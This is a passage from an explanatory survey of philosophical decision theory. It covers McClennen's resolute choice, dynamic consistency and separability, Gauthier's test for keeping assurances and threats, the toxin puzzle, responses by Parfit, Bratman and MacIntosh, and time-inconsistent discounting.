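**Dynamic consistency** requires that, at any choice node that at least one acceptable plan reaches, the agent accepts just those continuations that belong to plans it accepted at the start:

D(S)(n) = D(S(n)).

The condition requires nothing of an agent that has strayed onto a branch that none of its acceptable plans would have led to.

**Separability** requires the agent to choose at n as it would if the problem began there:

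D(S(n)) = D(S(n)ᵈ).

### How the conditions yield the axioms

Suppose that chance gives the agent prospect C with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes it to a node where it chooses between A and B. By the first two conditions, the plan to take A is acceptable at the start exactly when the mixture of A and C is acceptable in a choice between it and the mixture of B and C. By dynamic consistency, that plan is acceptable exactly when taking A is acceptable at the node. By separability, taking A is acceptable at the node exactly when it would be in a tree that began there, and by simple reduction, exactly when A is acceptable in a direct choice between A and B. So the agent must rank the mixtures in the same order as A and B, whatever C is, as Independence requires.

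The conditions also require the agent to have a consistent ranking. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek describes someone who has no idea how likely three events are and tries to minimise regret. For each event, this person compares what an option yields with the most that any option would have yielded, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

| Option | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Largest regret, all three available | Largest regret, only A and C available |
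|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

The regret minimiser picks A from A, B and C, but picks C when only A and C are available. Suppose they can either take B at once or go on to a node where they choose between A and C. The first two conditions imply that only the plan to get A is acceptable at the start. Dynamic consistency then makes A the only acceptable choice at the node, and separability makes it the only acceptable choice when only A and C are available. But the regret minimiser picks C in that case, so they must violate at least one of the four conditions.

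More generally, suppose the agent narrows its options to a smaller set that still contains something it found acceptable in the larger one. The conditions require it to accept exactly those options in the smaller set that it accepted before. An agent that always does this chooses as if from a single complete and transitive ranking. If that ranking also satisfies Independence and Continuity, the agent chooses as expected utility theory requires.

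### Which condition each chooser gives up

McClennen's main example keeps the sums and chances of the two-stage lottery but adds an option at the start. Instead of entering the lottery, the agent can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise, which is $1 more than the safe plan pays in each case. The made-up rule from earlier deducts $30 for any chance of ending up with nothing. If ending up with $1 counts as ending up with nothing, the rule values the ticket at $787, between the safe plan at $786 and the risky plan at $795.

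The naive chooser, whom McClennen calls myopic, enters the lottery intending to gamble but then takes the $2,400. Whatever happens in the draw, it ends up with a dollar less than if it had taken the extra ticket. The sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the ticket, though it would have chosen the risky plan if a machine could carry it out. The resolute chooser enters the lottery and gambles, although it would take the $2,400 if the problem began at the node.

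| Chooser | Simple reduction | Same choice at once or step by step | Dynamic consistency | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
| Sophisticated | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Resolute | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

Lotito explains that the sophisticated chooser first rules out the plans it expects to abandon, but still ranks the rest by their prospects.

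### The pragmatic argument

The table does not show which condition an agent should give up, but McClennen offers a practical test. According to Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction*, McClennen counts a principle as a requirement of rational choice only if people who violate it pursue their goals less effectively than they could have. Decision theorists already reason this way when they fault the naive chooser for losing the dollar. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) applies the same standard to the sophisticated chooser.

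A sophisticated chooser may have to pay someone to carry out its plan. If it binds itself, it also loses flexibility, and it loses freedom because other people or devices now act for it. Ulysses, tied to the mast, risks a mutiny by his crew. McClennen concedes that these drawbacks would be no objection if nobody could avoid them. But he thinks that only the agent's own disposition to reconsider at every node keeps it from the better outcome, and that it therefore has a reason to change that disposition.

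McClennen does not want resoluteness to mean that an earlier self simply overrules a later one. He borrows an idea from the economist Menahem Yaari, who treated a person at different times as a set of players with different interests. A plan is intrapersonally optimal if no other available plan is better from every player's standpoint. When a resolute agent avoids the losses that come with binding itself, it does better from both the earlier and the later standpoint.

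The lottery with binding on offer passes this test. At the start, the agent values gambling without binding at $795 and gambling with binding at $790. At the node, the values are about $2,396 and $2,391, so at both times the agent prefers to have gambled without paying the fee.

But in McClennen's own example, with the extra ticket, resoluteness does not do better from both standpoints. At the start the agent prefers the risky plan to the ticket, $795 to $787. Once it reaches the node, it knows that the ticket would have paid $2,401, which is more than the gamble is worth to it, so from the later standpoint the sophisticated chooser did better. The same is true when neither the ticket nor binding is available, since the sophisticated chooser then collects $2,400 at the node. Considering both standpoints therefore supports resoluteness over costly binding, but it does not support every plan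 that is best ex ante. Verbeek notes that McClennen claims resolute choice is superior only where the earlier and later selves can agree on what is best.

Even in the binding case, the later self would do better still if it had skipped the fee and then taken the $2,400. McClennen can reply that this was never a real option for an agent that knows itself, because an agent disposed to take the money would have foreseen doing so and paid for binding. But that is a reason to be resolute before the draw, and defenders of separability want a reason that still holds at the node.

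McClennen also allows a resolute agent to drop its plan if it learns something new about the outcomes, and he thinks it has less reason to be resolute if it doubts its own ability to choose rationally. He sets aside cases in which an outside force, such as a physically addictive drug, overwhelms the will. He doesn't treat the Sirens as such a force, and reads their story as one about someone who keeps reconsidering. He says he has shown only that separability is irrational in some contexts, not that resoluteness is always rational. But he concludes that, where resoluteness is available, weakness of will is a sign of imperfect rationality, and advice about binding oneself is for people who are not fully rational.

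Some critics reject the practical test itself. Verbeek discusses the philosopher David Velleman's objection that choosing a standard of rational choice for its results already presupposes a standard for making that choice. Verbeek hesitates to call the pragmatic argument circular, since a committed pragmatist will say that success is the right test. But he thinks success alone cannot show which way of choosing is rational, because a good way of choosing can lead to a bad result, just as a well-supported belief can be false.

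He also doubts that there is always a clear success to measure. The regret minimiser prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when comparing them two at a time. A resolute regret minimiser gets A and a sophisticated one gets B, but it is hard to call A the best outcome when the same person would swap it for C.

### Committing oneself, or preferring differently

McClennen describes the resolute chooser in two easily confused ways. In the first, the agent can commit itself. It resolves on a plan and later acts on that resolve, even when the plan requires a choice it would rather not make. McClennen writes that the plan that matters later is the one the agent actually adopted, not one it might have adopted or the one it would have been best to adopt.

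In the second, the agent's preferences depend on where it is in the decision tree. McClennen (1988) says in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that a rational agent never acts against the preferences it has among actions when it chooses. The only preferences it fails to maximise are those for outcomes considered apart from their context. He suggests that preferences that vary with context can be useful, and therefore rational.

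The second description helps with Steele and Stefánsson's question of how an agent could choose against its own preferences. The agent prefers to gamble at the node, so gambling does not go against its preferences. But then the agent needs a reason to prefer gambling there and not in a tree that begins at the same node. McClennen says the agent comes to treat its plans as settling later choices because it understands what it gains by doing so, and then behaves *as if* it valued carrying them out. He considers it ad hoc to say that the agent just happens to like keeping plans. Adrian Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* likewise treats resolve as an exercise of reason, not of will.

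The two readings have different implications for two people who enter the lottery with the same preferences. One compares the plans and decides to gamble if she reaches the node. The other enters on impulse without thinking about the later choice. Each draws one of the 34 lucky tickets. If resolve is a commitment, only the planner has made one, and the other should take the $2,400. If resolve is a preference that responds to the tree, both should gamble, because they face the same options after the same draw.

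The formal conditions do not settle the matter, since they refer only to acceptable plans and not to the plan an agent has adopted. Suppose the larger prize is about $2,473, which makes the two plans equally good at the start, and the agent adopts the risky one. Dynamic consistency still lets the agent take the $2,400 at the node, because the safe plan was also acceptable, but an agent who had committed to gambling would not be free to switch.

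Piper takes an intermediate position in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, on which an earlier commitment matters, but it need not have specified the choice the agent now faces. In one example, Phoebe has committed herself to being Timothy's friend but has never resolved to drive him to the hospital. Piper thinks resolute choice requires Phoebe to act as though she had.

We can't use the money saved on binding to decide between these readings. An agent that keeps its commitments and an agent whose preferences depend on the decision tree both expect to gamble, so both turn down the official's offer.

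### Turning resolve into a procedure

A decision adviser needs a way to find a resolute plan. The simplest method is to pick the best plan at the start and never revise it. Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, objects that this may require comparing too many plans, and that the decision maker's later selves may not go along with it. He looks for ways the selves could cooperate without the first one acting as a dictator. Their shared goal is to avoid dominated plans. One plan dominates another if it never leads to a worse outcome, whatever happens, and sometimes leads to a better one.

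Jaffray's example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone tosses a coin before drawing a ball. The agent dislikes unknown chances and treats a bet on black alone, or on yellow alone, as if it had, say, a 1/4 chance of winning. With small dollar amounts filled in, it has these options:

- After the toss, it can bet on red, which pays $100 if it wins.
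- After heads it can instead bet on black, and after tails on yellow. Either bet pays $100 if it wins, plus $2 whatever happens.
- Before the toss, it can choose a packaged bet that pays $100 on black after heads or yellow after tails, plus $1 whatever happens.

At the start, the agent likes the plan to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. The coin flip cancels out the unknown mixture of black and yellow, so this plan has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning and is worth $35.33. But after heads the agent values the bet on black at $27 and the bet on red at $33.33, so it would switch to red, and it would also switch after tails. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and takes the packaged bet, worth $34.33. Whatever happens, that bet pays exactly $1 less than the original plan, which the agent thought it could not follow.

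Jaffray first considers a minimal form of cooperation, in which each self makes only moves that belong to at least one undominated plan. The agent removes the other moves from the tree and then chooses in the sophisticated way. This prevents some obvious losses, but the agent may still combine moves from several undominated plans into one that is dominated.

His second procedure keeps track of whole plans. The agent assigns positive weights to the possible events and works back through the tree to find the plan with the highest weighted average payoff, which cannot be dominated. It repeats this with other weights to build a short list of such plans. Then it works back through the tree again, and the self at each node uses its real preferences to choose among continuations that belong to plans on the list. The later selves therefore influence the result, which is always undominated.

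Later selves may refuse to give up much, however. In the third procedure, each self accepts a continuation only if it is within a fixed amount of the best one it could otherwise get. In the urn example, a self that would sacrifice $7 accepts the bet on black after heads, while one that would sacrifice only $5 insists on red. If some self rejects each plan on the list, the procedure fails.

Jaffray shows that an agent can give up separability and still have a workable method of choosing. But he assumes that the selves are willing to cooperate and does not argue that rationality requires them to. His goal is also weaker than McClennen's. In the original lottery neither plan dominates the other, since the safe one pays more on ticket 1 and the risky one pays more on tickets 2 to 34. An agent that wants only to avoid dominated plans has no reason to gamble there.

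### From one person to shared rules

If a person can coordinate with their own future selves, perhaps different people can coordinate in the same way. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen notes that, under standard theory, rational people keep to common rules only if the rules are effectively enforced. Since enforcement uses up resources, they end up with a second-best result, much like a sophisticated chooser who uses resources to bind their later choices.

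McClennen illustrates this with a two-player game. The first player can end the game at once with 3 points each, or let the second player choose whether to trust him or play safe. If she trusts him, he chooses between 4 points each and an outcome that gives him 5 and her 1. If she plays safe, the best he can do is 2 points each. If he looked only ahead, he would take the 5 when trusted. She would therefore play safe, so he would end the game at once and they would get 3 each. If he were resolute, and she knew it, they would get 4 each.

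McClennen says that the first player's conflict is with his own future self, since the second player would gladly cooperate if she could rely on him. The case differs from the lottery because the lottery agent likes the risky plan best at the start, while this player would always prefer to get 5 points. The plan he keeps to is only the best one that the other player will join.

McClennen extends the argument to the prisoner's dilemma, where the players choose at the same time. He thinks two fully rational players should cooperate, provided each knows that the other is rational and reasons the same way. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so McClennen accepts that his theory has to reject the principle of choosing an option that is always better in this way, as well as separability over time. Someone could be resolute in the lottery without accepting this extension.

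McClennen's wider aim is to explain why people should treat rules as binding. He uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between rules of thumb, which people may set aside whenever they see a better option, and the rules of a practice, which do not allow them that choice. People can still debate and change a practice, but while it is in force they do not reconsider the reasons for it in every case. A resolute agent treats its plans similarly. McClennen argues that people who accept shared rules in this way can get the benefits of a constitution with less surveillance and punishment, and so with more privacy and freedom.

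McClennen recognises that real people often do not know whether others are rational or will cooperate, so they should cooperate only if they expect others to. Some people can also break rules without being caught. He thinks they usually won't gain by it if everyone else can do the same, because widespread cheating would leave them all worse off. The hard case is a small group that can cheat in secret without making cooperation collapse. He replies that the others can spend more on finding and punishing cheats, but he accepts that cheating may sometimes be rational. He still hopes that people living under a constitution will begin with enforcement and gradually drop it as they build up a record of cooperation. He offers this as an optimistic projection and gives no evidence that it happens.

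There is also a problem if more than one plan would make everyone better off. Lotito studies a game in which the first player moves, then the second, then the first again. Either can stop the game at each turn. Suppose their rankings are as follows:

| Outcome | First player's ranking | Second player's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 3rd | 4th |
| Second player stops | 4th | 2nd |
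| First player stops at the last move | 1st | 3rd |
| Nobody stops | 2nd | 1st |

Sophisticated players work backwards. The first player would stop at the last move, so the second would stop before that, and so the first stops at once. Both players would prefer either of the last two outcomes to this one. Naive players reach one of those two, because each keeps going in the hope of a favourite outcome until the first player stops at the last move. Sophisticated players can therefore both do worse than naive ones.

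Resolute players should also aim for one of those two outcomes, but they disagree about which. Lotito suggests they need some way to bargain, and McClennen says a theory of cooperation between several people will be incomplete without a theory of bargaining. A single person can face the same problem if two plans are better than the sophisticated outcome from every standpoint, but the earlier self prefers one and the later self prefers the other.

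## Gauthier on keeping assurances and carrying out threats

The philosopher David Gauthier reached a view close to McClennen's by thinking about what people can promise one another. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume. A farmer will harvest his crops next week, and his neighbour will harvest hers about a week later. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. The neighbour will help next week only if she expects the farmer to help her in return. But he is selling his farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so he has no future harvests or local reputation to protect, and he does not care about her. Once she has helped him, helping her will take work and gain him nothing.

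In a later version of the story, Gauthier puts numbers on the farmer's outcomes. Getting help without returning it is worth 10 to him, harvesting together is worth 8, and harvesting alone is worth 5. If he always does what will make his life go best from then on, he won't return her help once he has it. She can work this out, so she stays at home and he gets 5.

He could try lying, but in the story he is a poor deceiver and she is a good judge of sincerity, so she will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return.

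### Why he cannot give the assurance

The argument runs as follows:

1. To assure her sincerely, the farmer must intend to help her and believe that he will.
2. He knows that he is rational, so he can believe this only if he thinks he will have sufficient reason to help when the time comes.
3. If his reasons depend only on which act will then make his life go best, he will have no such reason, and he knows it.
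4. So he cannot give the assurance, and he gets 5 when he could have had 8.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer's reasons cannot all depend on which act is best at the time. He can also have a reason to help because helping is part of the best course of action he can choose. Taking her help and giving none would be better still, and he might end up doing that if he gave a sincere assurance and later broke it. But he can't choose that course in advance, because choosing to give a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it.

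Gauthier argues that being rational does not limit what people can do in the way that weakness limits what they can lift. A rational person can do many things and chooses among them on the basis of reasons. This is his answer to anyone who might say that 5 is the best a rational person in the farmer's position can do. If the farmer's reasons come from his aim, and acting on them correctly leaves him worse off by that aim than he could have been, Gauthier suspects a mistake about the reasons.

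It doesn't help to say that the farmer has a reason to return the favour but a stronger reason not to, because he would know which was stronger and expect to act on it. Nor does it help to say that the reason is strong now but will be weak in two weeks, because he can foresee that as well. But the argument shows only that the farmer must *believe* he will have sufficient reason to help. Parfit's objection starts from the point that a false belief would serve just as well.

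### Gauthier's test

Some commitments are not worth keeping, so Gauthier needs a way to tell which ones are. He calls an act intentionally compatible with the agent's earlier actions if the agent could have taken those actions while intending to perform this act. Someone can buy a plane ticket to Boston without intending to use it, so staying at home is compatible with having bought it. Refusing to help is incompatible with having sincerely promised to help.

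Gauthier first considers a rule that allows only acts compatible with everything the agent has done, but this rule is too strict. Suppose someone promises to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If the meeting matters little to either of them, he should break the promise.

He then considers a rule that requires compatibility only with the agent's earlier *rational* acts. This is too lax. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something he should have known the owner would sell for $50. Under this rule, he could take the item, say that his offer was a mistake, and refuse to pay. But an owner who knew that the buyer reasoned like this would not sell to him, and the buyer would miss a purchase worth making even at $100.

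Gauthier's solution is to compare keeping the commitment with having made none. When the time comes, the agent forms two expectations:

- how well its life will go if it does the best act compatible with its commitment; and
- how well its life would have gone if it had made no commitment of this kind and had done the best it could without one.

If keeping the commitment leaves the agent at least as well off as never having made it, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent does whatever is now best. The farmer gets 8 by returning the help and would have got 5 without the assurance, so he should help. He could now get 10 by staying at home, but that payoff is not part of the test.

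An agent may still have reason to keep a foolish commitment. Someone who offers too much on a whim may pay because the damage to their reputation from reneging would be worse than paying the price. Gauthier also allows people to change their minds if the situation differs from what they reasonably expected, or if their values change.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case in which the benefit comes from the intention alone. A wealthy scholar will put $1 million in someone's bank account at midnight if he believes then that the person intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and he will not check whether the person drinks the toxin.

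By eight o'clock the scholar has either paid or not, and drinking the toxin will only make the person ill. Kavka and many others conclude that drinking it cannot be rational. But people who accept this and know they are rational will have trouble intending to drink it, and so will not get the money.

Gauthier thinks a rational person drinks the toxin. Keeping to the intention leaves them with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having had neither. He points out that, for the money, most people would even let someone strap them to a couch overnight, with a tube in their mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight, if the scholar accepted this as evidence of intent. Deciding to drink would get them the same million without the night on the couch.

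Like the $5 fee in the two-stage lottery, the couch shows that being able to form the intention is valuable. Gauthier's opponents accept this but deny that drinking is rational once the money is in the bank. Gauthier replies that it would be mad not to be the sort of person who would drink. His opponents can accept that too, since being that sort of person may be worthwhile even if it means doing one irrational thing.

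The toxin puzzle is a harder case for Gauthier than the harvest. Although Gauthier says that his subject is rationality and not morality, readers may think that the farmer ought to help because his neighbour has relied on him. Nobody relies on the person with the toxin, and the scholar loses nothing if that person pours it away.

### Threats that fail

Gauthier tells another farming story to show that threats differ from assurances. The two farms share a lane to the public road, and the neighbour's farm lies further along it. She decides to stop helping to maintain the shared stretch because she knows that the farmer would rather maintain it alone than have no usable lane. He threatens to let the lane fall apart if she stops, and she would rather go on sharing the work than lose the lane.

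Suppose she ignores the threat. If he carries it out, he has no lane, which is worse for him than maintaining the lane alone, as he would have done if he had never made the threat. So by Gauthier's test he should not carry it out. He can see this in advance, so he can't sincerely make the threat.

| Commitment | Result of keeping it | Result of having made none | What the test recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
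| To help the neighbour, who has now helped | 8 | 5 | Help |
| To meet a friend come what may | A trivial meeting and a poor interview | Time to prepare | Break the promise |
| To pay $100 for something worth more than that | A gain, though a smaller one than necessary | No purchase | Pay |
| To drink the toxin, after the scholar has paid | $1 million and a day's illness | Neither | Drink |
| To abandon the lane, after the threat has failed | No usable lane | Maintaining it alone | Maintain it |

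The difference arises because the farmer has to keep his assurance only if it has worked and the neighbour has helped, whereas he has to carry out his threat only if it has failed.

### What Gauthier changed

In the 1980s, Gauthier had defended both keeping assurances and carrying out threats. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) distinguishes two kinds of people. Straightforward maximisers always choose the act that is best for them. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return, even when cheating would benefit them more. Gauthier argued that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser if people can read each other's dispositions well enough.

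A small calculation shows how well they must do this. Suppose that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual cheating 1/3, and cooperating with a cheat 0. Half the population are constrained maximisers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a cooperator and is cheated. In all other meetings both sides cheat. In a meeting with a random person, a constrained maximiser expects 1/3 + p/6 − q/6 and a straightforward one expects 1/3 + q/3. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if p is more than three times q.

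This shows when the disposition is worth having. Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have such a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He had applied this idea to nuclear deterrence in 1984. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, called deterrence "a parent of paradox". MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes a superpower's leader who wants as little harm as possible to anyone. An enemy threatens to attack and can read her character too well for a bluff to work. Only a sincere intention to retaliate will make an attack less likely, but retaliating would just add to the harm.

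Suppose an attack does 100 units of harm and retaliation does another 100. An attack is certain unless the leader threatens to retaliate, which lowers the chance to 1%. She expects 100 units of harm if she makes no threat and 2 if she makes one. On Gauthier's earlier theory, she should form the intention to retaliate because it reduces the expected harm so much, and if the attack comes anyway, she should retaliate because it was rational to intend to.

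By the 1994 test, she should not retaliate. Retaliation would bring the harm to 200, whereas it would have been 100 without the threat. Because she knows this, she cannot form the intention to retaliate, so she cannot deter the attack. Gauthier accepted that if the test is right, his defence of deterrence was wrong.

Gauthier had previously thought that an agent whose threat fails should review its earlier reasoning and carry out the threat if that reasoning still seems sound. He now thought this ignored the fact that the agent has learned that making the threat did not benefit it. The farmer who has to return his neighbour's help has not learned this about the assurance he gave.

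This reason is weaker than it looks. The leader knew the threat had a 1% chance of failing, and, as Verbeek notes of gambles in general, losing does not show that the choice was irrational. MacIntosh adds that refusing to threaten also has a serious downside. Under the new theory, the leader avoids an unlikely catastrophe but is certain to suffer an attack that she could very probably have prevented.

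Some assurances now fail as well. In the version of the harvest story with numbers, there is a 20% chance that harvesting together will turn out to be worth 0 to the farmer instead of 8. An assurance is still worth 6.4 to him on average if he always keeps it, which is more than the 5 he gets alone. But in the unlucky case keeping his word would leave him with 0, so he should break it, and he knows this beforehand. The only promise he can sincerely make is to help if he is lucky, and that is not enough for the neighbour. She gets 9 from harvesting alone. Harvesting together is worth 10 to her, but she gets 0 if she helps and he doesn't, so his conditional promise is worth only 8 to her on average.

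Gauthier's remedy is to let people commit to policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating against competitors that cut their prices. Retaliation may lose money in a particular case, but the firm should still retaliate if the policy has gained it more than that, because it is then better off than if it had never had the policy. A farmer might likewise adopt a policy of giving unconditional assurances. Over five harvests, one of them unlucky, he would get 32 by keeping every assurance and 25 by always working alone.

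No policy can include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the person who carried it out. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained, so the agent would have been better off without the policy. Gauthier admits that a rational agent may therefore be unable to make a threat that would very probably have saved the agent. He concludes that no account of reasons can make an agent's choices best from every point in time.

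Policies make the test's results depend on how much the agent has committed itself to. Two firms might face the same price cut and the same costs of retaliating, but only the one that had adopted a profitable policy would have reason to retaliate. Policies also bring back a problem that Gauthier wanted to avoid. When the firm retaliates, it knows that this threat has failed, and it will keep the profits it has already made whatever it does next.

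### How the test differs from resolute choice

McClennen's resolute chooser follows the plan that was best at the outset. Gauthier's agent also checks, when the time comes, that following the plan leaves it better off than having had no plan. Gauthier both criticised and defended McClennen's theory in his 1997 essay *Resolute Choice and Rational Deliberation*. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes the essay as elaborating and modifying resolute choice.

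The two-stage lottery shows how much difference Gauthier's 1994 test can make. At the node, the agent who planned to gamble values the gamble at about $2,396. Without the plan, it would have reached the same node after the same draw and taken $2,400. So by Gauthier's test, the plan has proved foolish and the agent should take the money, as it would if it considered only future outcomes.

The result is less clear if the official offered to bind the agent for $5. An agent that made no resolution would have paid and would now have a gamble worth about $2,391, which is worse than gambling for free. But the test compares the plan with the best the agent could have done without a resolution. Judged from the node, the best option was to refuse the offer and take the $2,400, so gambling still fails. Gauthier's theory therefore supports resolve in the harvest and the toxin puzzle, where the commitment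 itself produces the benefit, but gives little support to the agents with Allais preferences whom McClennen most wanted to defend.

### Parfit's rational irrationality

Derek Parfit thought that the farmer could get his neighbour's help without Gauthier's theory. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he describes a robber who breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may well kill the whole family anyway so that they can't help the police find him. So the man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill the children because he loves them. The robber can now see that threats will get him nothing.

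It was rational for the man to take the drug, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit would treat the farmer the same way. The farmer should convince himself, if he can, that he will have good reason to return the help, because he can then give a sincere assurance. But the belief will be false, and acting on it will be irrational.

Gauthier discusses an objector who holds this position and says the objector may be Parfit. Gauthier thinks the position relies on a misleading comparison with belief. A useful belief can still be false, because truth is a standard that doesn't depend on how people form beliefs. The objector assumes actions have a similar standard, which is whether they make the agent's life go best from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept such a standard. He would judge a way of deliberating by how well people's lives go when they use it, including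 what it makes possible. On his view, an action is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it.

Gauthier argues that if rational deliberation need not defeat its own purpose, it is a mistake to adopt a theory on which it does. He does not accuse the objector of inconsistency. But his own theory also defeats its purpose in some cases, since it stops agents from making threats that would probably save them. The two theories therefore differ in how often this happens, which supports Gauthier's theory less strongly than if it never defeated its purpose.

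The robbery shows that a state can be worth having even though the acts it leads to are irrational. Gauthier can accept this because the drugged man, unlike the farmer, is not deliberating. But he then needs to explain why usefulness makes a way of deliberating rational when it doesn't make other useful states rational. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Parfit continued to argue in a later collection of essays on Gauthier that it is not always rational to act on a disposition that was rational to form or keep.

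Darwall (2022) thinks the dispute partly reflects two ways of building a theory of rationality. One starts with what rational conduct should achieve and derives from that which acts and which people are rational. The other starts with an ideal of a rational person and counts acts as rational if they follow from that person's principles. Parfit's defence of maximising assumes the first approach.

### Whether the comparison is still relevant

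Michael Bratman, who has his own theory of why plans matter, objects that Gauthier's test relies on a comparison with an alternative the person no longer has (*Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, 2009). In the toxin puzzle, the test compares drinking the toxin with a life in which the person never formed the intention and never got the money. Bratman argues that this comparison should not decide what the person does, because by eight in the morning that life is no longer open to them. They can drink the toxin and be ill or pour it away, and they keep the million either way.

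Gauthier had already granted that the alternative may no longer be available. He asks the agent only to use it to decide whether the commitment still counts, not to choose it. He also thinks that people cannot sincerely intend to drink the toxin if they mean to reconsider in the morning, even if they are sure they will decide to drink it. To form the intention, they have to exclude pouring the toxin away from the options they will consider.

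This explains what someone must be like at midnight to get the money. But people can sincerely intend to drink and still reconsider at eight. Gauthier can say they are no longer deliberating in the way that got them the million, and they can agree but ask why that matters now. He needs them to accept a whole way of deliberating because of its overall effects, but in this case they will never need it again.

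The philosopher John Broome takes an intermediate position in the same collection as Parfit. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks an intention is not itself a reason to act but has some authority until the agent repudiates it. On that view, the person with the toxin seems free to repudiate the intention after breakfast.

### MacIntosh's alternative

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's theories have what he calls a reversion problem. The farmer adopts the intention to help because having it serves his aims. After the neighbour has helped, intending to stay at home serves those aims better. If his aims made it rational to adopt the first intention, they now make it rational to replace it. The neighbour can foresee this, so she doesn't help.

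Gauthier suggested in correspondence that someone whose commitments reverted in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks that any agent who changes only how it deliberates will have this problem. He proposes that the agent change its aims instead. Before giving the assurance, the farmer should come to care more about keeping his word than about what he wanted before. The farmer then has no reason to go back on his word, because he now wants most to help.

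The leader who wants to deter an attack should make a similar change. She starts out wanting as little harm as possible, and should come to make an exception for harm she inflicts in carrying out a threat that made an attack less likely. She can then sincerely intend to retaliate. If she finds out that the enemy could never have been deterred, the new desire no longer applies and she need not retaliate.

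MacIntosh also argues that rejecting such changes leads to contradiction. Suppose a theory requires people to do whatever advances their aims but never to form an intention to act against them, and a hypnotist can make the leader want to retaliate after an attack. The theory recommends seeing the hypnotist because doing so would advance her aims, but also rules it out because it would give her a forbidden intention. Parfit could reply that this confuses two questions, because an intention can remain irrational even when it is rational to cause oneself to have it.

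One obvious difficulty is that people can't change what they want just because it would be useful. MacIntosh answers that a fully rational person's desires would change automatically, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. But a reward for holding a belief, unlike evidence, has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The leader's new desire is useful because of its effect on the enemy, so it is more like a belief that someone has paid her to hold. Gauthier notes that people cannot simply decide to adopt such beliefs.

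Another worry is that the change would be in bad faith, particularly for someone who began by caring about harm to others. MacIntosh compares the change with moral education. Children start out selfish, and adults who can tell when children are pretending reward them only when they come to care about fairness for its own sake. The children acquire new aims because their old aims made it worthwhile, and few people think this is irrational. MacIntosh accepts that the same process could turn a decent person into someone who wants to retaliate.

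If MacIntosh is right, the farmer does not need to be resolute when he helps his neighbour. He is doing what he most wants at the time, and the earlier commitment matters because he changed his desires to make it. MacIntosh therefore does not have to explain how someone can rationally act against their own preferences, but he abandons the claim that a person who still cares only about his own harvest has reason to help.

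Gauthier eventually moved away from that claim too. Hurley's *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected essays, reports that his late work rejects the idea that individual acts are rational only if they maximise. Gauthier came to think that rational people should look for outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, and so should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. He also came to see personal benefit as only one source of reasons. People benefit from having friends, but they can have friends only if they sometimes act for their friends' sake and not for that benefit. Gauthier thought keeping promises works the same way. On this later view, the farmer can have a reason to help simply because he said he would.

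## Plans and temptation

Someone who likes to work after dinner decides to drink only one glass of wine with the meal. Halfway through dinner, they would rather have a second glass than a productive evening, but if they drink it, by bedtime they will wish they had stopped at one. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman asks whether it can be rational for such a person to refuse the second glass while they still prefer to drink it.

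The diner's preference itself changes for an hour or so and then changes back, which doesn't happen in the two-stage lottery. At the table, the diner disagrees both with what they decided earlier and with what they will think afterward.

### How a smaller reward overtakes a larger one

Strotz's consumers keep to their plans if they discount the future at a constant rate. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments which suggest that people and other animals often discount differently, so that a small reward can overtake a larger, later one as it comes near. One simple formula with this effect values a reward of size A that is D days away at

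V = A / (1 + D).

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 50 on day 10 or a reward of 100 on day 14, but not both.

| Day | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 20.0 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the larger reward. The two rewards are worth the same to it on day 7, and after that the smaller one is worth more. The smaller reward's value doubles between day 9 and day 10, because the wait for it falls from one day to none, while the larger reward's value rises by only a fifth. If the agent takes the smaller reward of 50, by day 14 it will wish it had waited.

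With a constant discount rate, the agent would never change its mind. If each day's delay takes 10% off a reward's value, the four extra days always reduce the 100 to about 66% of what it would otherwise be worth, so the larger reward is worth 1.31 times as much as the smaller one on every day up to day 10.

### The self-torturer

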